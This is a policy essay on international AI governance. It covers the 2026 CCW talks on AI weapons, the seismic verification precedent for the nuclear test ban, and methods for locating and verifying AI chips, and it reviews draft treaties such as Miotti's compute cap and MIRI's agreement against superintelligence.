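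In September 2026 an expert group agreed by consensus on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument on AI weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute, more than 70 states said that month they were ready to negotiate a binding one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed a sixth protocol. They wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027, starting from the agreed elements, and a draft by the end of that year (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). The diplomat due to chair the CCW committee proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

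The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, but they did not open treaty negotiations and left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, writes that around 100 countries had supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

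In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) described how the text weakened. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the news agencies reported the same result.

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, brackets surrounded the main provisions. Delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol".
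3. On Friday afternoon, a new version called for a "framework protocol". Few delegates seemed to know what this meant, since the convention was already a framework.
4. During the night it became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, at first with a presumption that it would be a protocol and then without one.
5. At about two o'clock, the text still said that states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
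6. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both were gone.

The conference's Swiss chair called the outcome a significant achievement in a divided world. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told Farge that it was disappointing but could have been much worse. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The talks will continue and could still produce a protocol, but the mandate requires consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block one.

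Supporters of a treaty had much of what advocates of ready drafts recommend. The framework had been in force for decades, the parties had agreed on elements of a text, most governments wanted to proceed, and reports of civilian deaths from such weapons in Ukraine added urgency. But supporters lacked the consent of the states building the weapons, and the convention's procedures gave those states a veto.

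Some observers now want to negotiate elsewhere, as willing states did after earlier talks under the same convention disappointed campaigners. Those states wrote separate treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties changed what many armies did, though the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

### When a framework helps

The ozone and air pollution treaties worked partly because reluctant states could not stop the others. A large majority could tighten the CFC limits, and states that wanted to cut sulphur went ahead without Britain. States should therefore agree on an AI framework's decision rules at the start, before anyone knows which country a particular decision will hurt.

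States sign framework conventions easily because they give up so little, and the possibility of being outvoted later would deter some of them. The United States and China would be unlikely to let other countries vote on their most advanced models. A narrower power, like the one in the Montreal Protocol, might be more acceptable. For example, states could agree to report training runs above a compute threshold and allow a large majority to lower that threshold, within a fixed range, after a serious incident. The new threshold could then take effect in months without another round of ratifications.

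Going ahead without unwilling countries is also less useful for AI than it was for sulphur. Every tonne of sulphur that Sweden's neighbours stopped emitting helped Sweden, whether or not Britain joined. Limits on frontier AI would be much weaker without the United States or China, and the countries that joined might be less willing to hold back.

A framework becomes a substitute for action when it requires no further steps. Governments can then point to the treaty and its annual meetings while they discuss firm rules indefinitely. States that oppose limits may prefer this to refusing openly, because it keeps the majority talking in a forum where opponents can block decisions.

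A framework convention takes little political effort before a crisis, and the forum, scientific body and voting rules it creates could later save years. The same treaty adopted after a crisis could relieve the pressure for real limits, as a notification treaty could.

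## Building verification before there is a treaty

Verification takes longer to prepare than a treaty text because it requires instruments that both sides trust, a record of where the chips were at the start, and inspectors who know what to look for. Governments negotiated the treaty banning nuclear tests in less than three years, but they relied on a monitoring system that scientists had been designing since the 1970s.

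### The seismologists in Geneva

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground like an earthquake, so seismologists can record it from other countries. In the 1950s they disagreed about how far away they could detect one. After the first fully contained American underground test, in 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected it no more than 400 km away. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that seismologists protested and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 km.

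Experts from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva in 1958 and discussed a worldwide network of about 170 monitoring posts, which governments never built. The 1963 test ban covered the atmosphere, outer space and the sea but left underground testing legal. According to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, underground tests were left out because scientists did not yet have a basis for checking a ban on them.

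Scientists kept meeting, but two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded in 1973 that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. Sweden proposed a permanent group, and on 22 July 1976 the UN's disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members came from both blocs and from non-aligned countries such as India. They were to specify a network of seismic stations, the links between them, and the centres that would process the data.

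The Group published its basic design in March 1978. More than 50 stations would promptly send a short summary of every signal, including its arrival time and strength, and supply full recordings of suspicious events on request. The members then tested and revised the design in three global trials, using mainly natural earthquakes.

| Trial | What the scientists tested | Scale and outcome |
|---|---|---|
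| 1984 | Exchange of signal summaries, mostly over the World Meteorological Organization's lines | Experimental data centres on three continents analysed the results |
| 1991 | Summaries and full recordings, over faster links | About 3 megabytes of data a day; up to four data centres working in parallel |
| January 1995 to February 2000 | A working prototype with a single data centre near Washington | More than 50 countries took part; over 200 facilities sent data; analysts listed 99,212 events |

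Negotiations on a complete ban began in Geneva in 1994. The mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, required negotiators to take the Group's work into account. Ringdal and colleagues, two of whom had been members, write that the negotiators drew heavily on the Group's work. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996, while the third trial was still running.

The treaty's drafters adopted the Group's basic design, with 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations and one international data centre. They modelled three more networks on the seismic one, to detect radioactive particles, sound waves in the air and sound waves in the sea. The prototype data centre finished transferring its software to the permanent centre in Vienna in early 2002. The completed system will have 337 facilities. Officials certified the first in 2000 and had certified 303 by late 2021,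 25 years after governments agreed on the text. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) credits the Group with keeping the idea of a ban alive when there was little or no political interest in one. Dahlman, who later chaired the Group, concluded that scientists can do the technical work before governments commit to negotiating. He also thought the Group's official link to the disarmament conference mattered because it let states justify spending on stations and tests.

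The case also shows that verification can do little without political will. By the late 1960s seismologists could already monitor underground tests to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, but the complete ban came only after the Cold War. It is still not in force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not. The Group's work made a good treaty possible once governments wanted one, but there is little sign that it sped up their decision.

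Seismologists also had an easier job than AI inspectors would. Shock waves cross borders, so stations in Norway could record Soviet tests without Soviet permission, and scientists could practice daily on earthquakes. People outside a building can detect much less about an AI model being trained inside it.

### Finding the chips

To verify compliance with a limit on AI training, inspectors would have to find the world's large stocks of AI chips, confirm what those chips are doing, and make sure nobody has a hidden facility.

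Nobody has a complete list of where frontier AI chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities housing 15% of an estimated 20.2 million such chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a government could find more. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to a particular company, but not necessarily to a location. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

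New chips are much easier to track than existing ones. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and a single company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. A registry could therefore record each chip from the factory to the data centre. If it covered every new chip, inspectors would have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began. Each year without a registry adds more chips to that search.

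That search is the weakest part of any AI agreement. Satellites reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, largely because of their cooling equipment. Smaller sites can look like ordinary buildings. At 10^15 operations per second each, 10,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in

10^24 ÷ (10^15 × 10,000) = 100,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours. In practice chips run well below full speed, so it might take several days. A site at the edge of what satellites reliably detect could therefore quickly break the 10^24 limit proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft forbids more than 16 H100s or their equivalent outside monitored facilities. Sixteen chips would need about two years to reach the same limit, but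 no satellite could find a group that small.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Tracking new chips and monitoring known facilities hold up better. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that monitoring declared chips cannot rule out research in small secret data centres, and that the results of this research could then improve training there.

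### Checking what the chips do

No single method covers all three tasks.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who received each new chip | Where older chips are, unless owners declare them | Possible with today's concentrated industry |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building, and whether they stay there | What they are calculating | Ready, but intrusive |
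| Power meters and cloud providers' records | Whether a site is running large, sustained workloads | With certainty, whether the work is AI training | Usable with cooperative operators |
| Recording data traffic and rerunning work | Whether declared work matches the records | Anything about undeclared sites | Small pilots |
| Hardware-based attestation | What a chip did or where it is | Anything about chips without the feature | Mostly years away |
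| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret plans | Proof that other countries can easily check | Ready |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that instruments miss | That silence means compliance | Ready to set up |

The best-tested methods tend to be the most intrusive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as established but invasive. It also describes a method that it classes as novel but non-invasive, which locates a chip by how quickly it answers a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most 300 km away. The method can confirm that a chip is near where its owner says it is, but it can't show what the chip is doing.

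Software can already recognise AI training from a data centre's power use, network traffic and chip activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites tests in which it did so with 95% accuracy. Those tests took place in cloud environments where operators cooperated, and nobody has systematically measured accuracy when an operator disguises the work. Nor has anyone published how often inspectors relying on power readings alone would mistake other work, such as a climate simulation, for AI training.

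A stronger check compares the operator's declarations with independent records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a version that works at the data centre's connection to the outside world:

1. A device records all traffic in and out as hashes, short digital fingerprints that do not reveal the content, and adds the time.
2. The operator declares what work the computers did.
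3. When inspectors ask, the operator has to show that the declared work matches the fingerprints.

Inspectors can also rerun a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combines these reruns with a check that the declared jobs add up to the total computing a site could have done, which power meters help estimate. A large gap would mean that the operator had left something out.

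With hardware-based attestation, the chip produces a signed record of its work. H100s already count their operations, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and the operator can access them through the chip's own software. A reliable version would need protected circuits in new chips. Even then, a state would have to trust that the manufacturer had not hidden a weakness in them, which would be hard for China if the designer were American.

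Human sources need no new technology, and they are among the few ways to learn about an undeclared facility. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement but are uncertain how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A small secret site employs few people who could report it. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's permission. Soviet objections to on-site inspections had blocked arms control, and according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, seismographs and other intelligence. However, a government may be unwilling to reveal how it knows about a violation, which makes it harder to convince others.

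### How long it would take

Recent estimates of how soon verification could begin range from immediately to eight years, mainly because they concern different equipment. Physical inspections could start at once, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Inspectors would count chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. The same study found that the vast majority of the approaches it reviewed still needed years of research.

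The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic. It concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, and could use existing hardware to check some agreements. Baker and colleagues think external devices could work with chips already in use, but expect both these devices and on-chip features to be vulnerable to circumvention until engineers make substantial progress.

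Building the checks into chips takes longest. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for a treaty, such as on-chip metering, were the least mature. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If chipmakers began in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, he warns, chip production may have spread to more countries and companies and become harder to control.

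The existing pilots are tiny compared with the sites an agreement on frontier AI would have to cover, which hold many thousands of chips. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the British engineering firm Amodo, describes two of them. Amodo is building a system that records traffic and reruns work on one rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing verification methods on several racks, where a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes both the failures and the successes.

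Amodo's head, Tom Milton, estimates in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026) that only about 15 engineers worldwide work full time on AI verification, and that total spending so far is below £15 million. Milton's firm would benefit from more funding, but even if true spending were several times higher, it would be small compared with the roughly $450 million (not adjusted for inflation) that the United States had spent on its seismic research programme for the test ban by 1970. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

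AI also lacks an equivalent of the Geneva group, in which governments gave scientists from rival states a long-term mandate. In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues), a joint study of the possibilities and limits of cooperation. The study is a useful start, but it does not commit either government to installing and testing equipment.

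If a crisis came next year, states could still verify a crude agreement, because it is easier to confirm that a data centre is switched off than that it is doing only permitted work. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuous access to the chips, and would power down any hardware that nobody could verify. Better verification tools would let more of the harmless work continue. If states don't prepare these tools, they may still reach an agreement, but it would be much blunter and more disruptive for ordinary users of AI.

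### Secrets and surveillance

Inspectors who can see what a chip is doing might also see a company's model weights, its training methods or a customer's data. They might pass this information to a rival state, or thieves might steal it from them. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their draft. A government could reasonably conclude that even helping to develop the equipment would expose too much.

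Supporters reply that careful design can reduce this risk, and that they need time before a treaty to find out by how much. Inspectors can check narrow claims, such as that a cluster is running an approved model, without receiving the model. They can also analyse sensitive records inside a secure facility. Milton cites a precedent from 1988 and 1990, when Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to see whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. AI companies and governments could run similar exercises in their own data centres now, before foreign inspectors are there to see any information that leaks.

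Surveillance is a harder problem. A registry of chips and their users would exist whether or not a treaty followed, and a government could use it to watch companies or researchers it disliked. Equipment that measures a chip's work could also become a way to switch the chip off. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power. They would limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a summary of the UN advisers' work, also mentions audits by several countries to look for hidden surveillance features in the hardware.

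These safeguards would help, but it is much easier to test in a trial whether equipment leaks secrets than to predict what a future government will do with a registry. This favours developing external devices first. States could remove them if an agreement ended or someone abused it, whereas a control built into every new chip would remain for as long as the chip was in use.

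## The draft AI agreements that already exist

People have been drafting treaties for frontier AI since 2023, without waiting for the equipment to verify them. The fullest draft is the agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the dangers of superintelligence. Each of its fifteen articles has notes on the reasons for it and the treaties it copies. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter and informal version, followed in May 2026, and the full agreement appeared in conference proceedings that July.

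Other proposals are less complete or have a different purpose. Cass-Beggs and colleagues outlined a framework convention, and Scholefield and colleagues proposed a treaty whose main obligations would take effect only after a trigger event. The encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* also mentions a Munich Draft for a Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights, which comes from legal scholars and, like the Council of Europe's convention, is mainly about rights.

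### The 2023 drafts

One of the first draft agreements was Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, a blueprint that would limit training to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, called for a treaty with compute thresholds that fall over time, a joint safety laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN, shared access to safe models, and a commission to monitor compliance.

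That October, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) recommended a global cap on training compute, a multinational consortium for advanced AI, and compulsory safety evaluations. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), written with Wasil's help, then set out the cap in fourteen draft articles. States would regulate AI systems trained with more than 10^21 FLOP and ban those above 10^24. They would also set up a hotline and regularly test whether they could stop a training run or cut off access to a dangerous model.

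Miotti's ban covers possession and use as well as development, and makes no exception for existing models. GPT-4, which took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, was already on sale, so any country that joined would have had to order it withdrawn. The treaty leaves enforcement mostly to an international agency that its parties would still have to negotiate. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two states ratified it, even if neither had an AI industry.

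### What the MIRI agreement would prohibit

MIRI's text is for governments that already accept the premise, stated in its preamble, that superintelligence would lead to the deaths of all people. Under Article I, the parties may not develop superintelligence, allow anyone in their territory to develop it, or carry out activities that "materially advance" towards it. They must also assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop countries outside the agreement from doing these things. MIRI modelled Article I on the first article of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which nuclear-armed states promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help other countries get them. MIRI's version goes further because MIRI thinks that refusing to help others build superintelligence would not be enough.

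Article II defines superintelligence as AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so the agreement presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are doing.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or oversight |
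| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that existed before the agreement | Prohibited |

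The main limit is lower than the amount of compute developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict how much training makes a model dangerous. Unlike Miotti, they would let people keep using existing models, since governments cannot recall weights that are already public. The limit on further training is meant to stop people from substantially improving those models.

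The limit on unmonitored hardware, 16 H100s or their equivalent, works together with these thresholds. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips work with 8-bit numbers at half their top speed, which comes to about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second each. Sixteen of them would reach the level where monitoring starts in

10^22 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

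or about a week. The prohibited level is a hundred times higher and would take them two years. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore break the reporting rule quite easily, but would find it slow to break the ban.

Limits on computing power would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to build more capable AI with less of it. Article VIII would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on designing and making better AI chips. An international body would sort this work into research that governments must monitor and research they must prohibit. The prohibition would also cover funding, teaching and publishing. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

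American and Chinese officials could check this by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only around 5,000 technical staff, and a few hundred people may be critical. But a ban on research covers far more people than a ban on giant training runs. They estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

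### Collecting the chips

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find all its larger chip clusters, move them into declared facilities and hand over a register. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Companies could keep ownership of their hardware, and large data centres could stay where they are, with inspectors inside. Owners of smaller clusters would often have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely.

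The accompanying timetable is more realistic than the legal deadline. Its targets are to have clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest, down to 16, would take up to two years, so a government that followed the timetable exactly would break Article V after four months.

Monitoring would also cover chip factories and their main suppliers. Production would have to stop wherever inspectors could not track it. Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips, which is one of the draft's main incentives to join.

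Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its existing arrangement for nuclear safeguards. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

### Who decides, and what happens when someone cheats

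An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, who could later add others. A technical body under the council would run the inspections, and its director could tighten the compute limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Only the council could amend the agreement, so other countries could recommend changes but not vote on them.

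All of the council's active decisions need the agreement of both members, so each can veto short-notice "challenge" inspections on its own territory. The council could not find either country in breach unless that country voted against itself. MIRI modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose own council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. Separate American and Chinese verification programmes, using each country's own intelligence services, would partly make up for these vetoes.

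In ordinary disputes, a country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council can then help to settle the matter, demand extra monitoring, order the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions.

Article XII goes much further. Any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules may take "protective actions", even in a country that has not joined. These can include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Such actions must be a last resort, except in emergencies, and the attacker must publicly state its targets and what would make it stop attacking. The other parties promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression.

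Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think a clear threat deters better and written conditions may limit abuse. But the attacking state would judge its own evidence, and the council would review the attack only afterwards, when the United States or China could veto any finding against itself. The legal basis is also doubtful. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. The parties also cannot waive the Charter's protection of a state that has not signed the agreement.

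Leaving would be difficult too. A country must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face protective actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this is stricter than the withdrawal rules they found in earlier treaties. They had in mind North Korea, which left the NPT and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

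Most of the agreement's other mechanisms have a precedent:

| Part of the MIRI agreement | Main precedent | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Limits below current levels | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922, which made navies scrap ships | Existing models stay in use |
| Numerical cap on testing or training | Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons | The technical body can change the cap, subject to veto |
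| Declared sites and registers | START I, 1991, on long-range nuclear weapons | Mostly covers private property |
| Monitoring of factories | INF Treaty, 1987, on medium-range missiles, which put inspectors at factory gates | Covers an entire supply chain |
| Deadline for answering complaints | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993: ten days | Five days |
| Control of research | US Atomic Energy Act, 1946, which made nuclear weapons data secret by default | Applies internationally, to work that is now largely public |

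Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent shows that a mechanism is politically possible, but not that it will work for AI. It is uncertain whether the arms treaties show even political possibility for AI, because most of them restricted weapons that governments already owned, while a limit on AI training would fall mainly on private companies with millions of customers.

### The coalition and the price

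The agreement starts with the United States and China because Scher and colleagues think no other combination could hold. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without making others do the same, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect nearly every other state to follow if the two countries lead together, either to get access to chips or because of pressure from sanctions.

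*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier and more global version from the same project, accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would give every party a vote in an annual conference and create a 15-member council, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. A simple majority could order an inspection. It would be better at catching a great power that cheated, which may also make the great powers less willing to sign it.

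The two-country version has its own problem, because China objects to checks that expose model weights. The MIRI agreement requires developers to give copies of a partly trained model, on request, to the technical body, which must pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing. Under a later article, parties will not gain access to models they did not train. Negotiators from either country would notice that the two provisions are hard to reconcile.

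Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their draft the world would give up beneficial uses of more advanced AI, possibly for decades, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Industry and financial markets would lose money, and inspections might leak secrets. Some of the new powers could help an authoritarian government, though they think uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of this. They say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They also write that the draft's numbers are their best guesses and that readers should treat them "only as guesses".

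They judged that the plan would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it in late 2025. It focuses on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research substantially. If models can do that, governments would also have to control how people run them, which requires more invasive monitoring.

### How ready are they?

Chatham House sets three requirements for an off-the-shelf agreement:

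1. Its core must be fixed. States need to agree early on its scope, main obligations and wording, on how they will carry it out, and in general terms on how they will deal with violations.
2. It must be modular and adjustable, so that governments can pick the parts that suit the crisis and amend them later.
3. Governments must be able to use enforcement mechanisms that already exist, alone or alongside new ones.

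The first requirement is partly political, so outside experts cannot meet it just by drafting a good text. The table therefore scores how complete each text is and lists government support separately.

| Draft | Fixed core | Modular and adjustable | Existing enforcement | Government endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | Partly: clear limits, but no agency | Partly: yearly review of the limits, but a single package | Weak: states report their own hardware and refer suspects to the UN Security Council | None known |
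| MIRI, two-country version, 2025 | Mostly: detailed obligations, unfinished annexes | Partly: limits can change in a day, but the articles depend on each other | Partly: uses intelligence services and export controls, but needs a new inspectorate | None known |
| MIRI, global version, 2025 | Mostly: similar obligations, unfinished annexes | Partly: same | Weak to partial: relies more on a new agency | None known |
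| CIGI framework convention, 2024 | Weak: an outline | Strong: separate protocols | Weak: mostly new bodies | None known |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Strong: final text | Partly: parties choose how to cover companies | Partly: national authorities, no international inspectors | 21 signatories; the EU has ratified |

The text that governments wrote scores best, but it hardly covers frontier development. Among the others, the more detailed drafts tend to be less flexible. CIGI's protocols are easy to separate because nobody has written their rules yet. MIRI's provisions are much harder to separate because the ban on large training runs depends on the chip register, the register depends on inspections, and the right to use force depends on most of the preceding articles.

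Chatham House is less clear about how much must be settled early. It wants states to agree on enforcement in general terms from the first draft, but it also sees an advantage in leaving the complex questions of enforcement, cost-sharing and sovereignty until governments approve the agreement. Leaving them until then would make drafting easier, but the same approach left the Pandemic Agreement without its most important annex.

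### What is still missing

A government that wanted to adopt one of these texts now would find large gaps, starting with the definitions. Miotti's draft counts only 32-bit operations. Developers mostly train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so on a literal reading much of that training would not count. MIRI's draft covers lower precision, but MIRI acknowledges that its definition of AI may be broad enough to include spellcheckers. Miotti's draft also bans any AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks, and a lawyer could argue that this describes models already on sale.

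The MIRI agreement has no rules on signature, ratification or entry into force, although several of its deadlines run from the day it enters into force. Miotti's text has these clauses but lacks an agency, so each draft could fill some of the other's gaps.

MIRI also leaves much to annexes that nobody has written. These annexes would have to define an AI chip, list the equipment for making one, and explain how inspectors monitor a factory or certify that a chip has been destroyed. The nuclear guidelines had already settled details of this kind before Chernobyl.

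The drafts include no budgets either. MIRI would have the council's members pay, initially the United States and China, but gives no total and no split between them. The global version would adapt the scale the UN uses for its members' contributions. Neither draft includes an estimate of how many inspectors the world would need.

None of the existing drafts includes a model national law that a parliament could debate, which is also a gap. Each country would need legal powers to search for chips, move them and punish forbidden research. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies, and that the US government can take private property for public use if it pays compensation.

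Under Miotti's treaty, the Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish versions are equally authentic, which is the usual UN practice, but Miotti has published only the English version. MIRI's draft has no language clause. An agreement between the United States and China would need a Chinese text that both sides accept, with agreed terms for concepts such as "post-training". Translators could start on that now.

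The most serious gap is that no government sponsors these drafts. Ten organisations, including PauseAI Global, have joined Rufo Guerreschi's Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named after a failed American proposal from 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Such groups can lobby, but only a government can formally propose a treaty to other governments. That government need not be powerful. Micronesia and Mauritius made the first formal proposal to cut HFCs, seven years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment.

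### A complete plan or a few small ones

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt their whole agreement soon, but offer it as an end goal. A complete text is useful because its drafters have to work out how the parts fit together, critics can find the vetoes, contradictions and missing clauses before a crisis, and engineers can see what verification has to achieve. If MIRI is right about the danger, a weaker agreement might only reassure people while the dangerous work continued.

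Others doubt that AI will ever have one comprehensive treaty. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a patchwork of institutions, each handling part of the work. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, notes that states may find the monitoring in agreements on advanced AI unpalatable. Governments showed similar reluctance in the nuclear conventions of 1986, when they adopted the undemanding parts of the guidelines and left joint planning optional. Chatham House also suggests tools that need no treaty, such as extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

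An ambitious draft could even make the modest steps harder. A government willing to share a list of its data centres might hesitate if the best-known use for that list were choosing targets under Article XII.

MIRI proposes modest steps toward adopting its draft agreement. The United States and China would start by jointly promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, confidentially disclose their most consequential AI systems each year, and warn each other before major training runs. They would negotiate binding limits only after taking these steps. Scher and colleagues also expect separate agreements to cover different parts of their draft, as happened with nuclear weapons.

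These early steps are the ones governments would be most likely to accept in the weeks after a crisis, but they are also the least developed. MIRI describes them in short lists, while the full prohibition has fifteen annotated articles. Miotti gives the hotline only a few sentences. The full draft is worth keeping as a benchmark, but the most useful next texts would probably be much shorter: a notification agreement for large training runs, a hotline protocol, and a common format for registering chips, each complete enough for a foreign ministry to use on its own.

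## How long a draft stays usable

Short texts like these would also stay usable longer. A hotline protocol written in 2026 would probably still work in 2036, since it depends mainly on officials answering the phone. The MIRI agreement may go out of date sooner because it relies on limits on training compute, and developers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less. A draft can also go out of date when its intended parties change or the treaties it copies expire.

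### The arithmetic of a compute limit

Suppose algorithms become *g* times more efficient every year. A model that takes T FLOP to train today will take T ÷ g next year and T ÷ g² the year after. To exclude the same capability after *t* years, a limit must fall to

T ÷ g^t.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put *g* at about 6. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score for 179 models. In three families of Meta's Llama models, each built with a single training recipe, the score rose by an average of 0.168 points whenever compute grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). The leading models also gained 0.297 points a year that extra compute could not explain, which Ho and colleagues attribute to better algorithms and data. This gives

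g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

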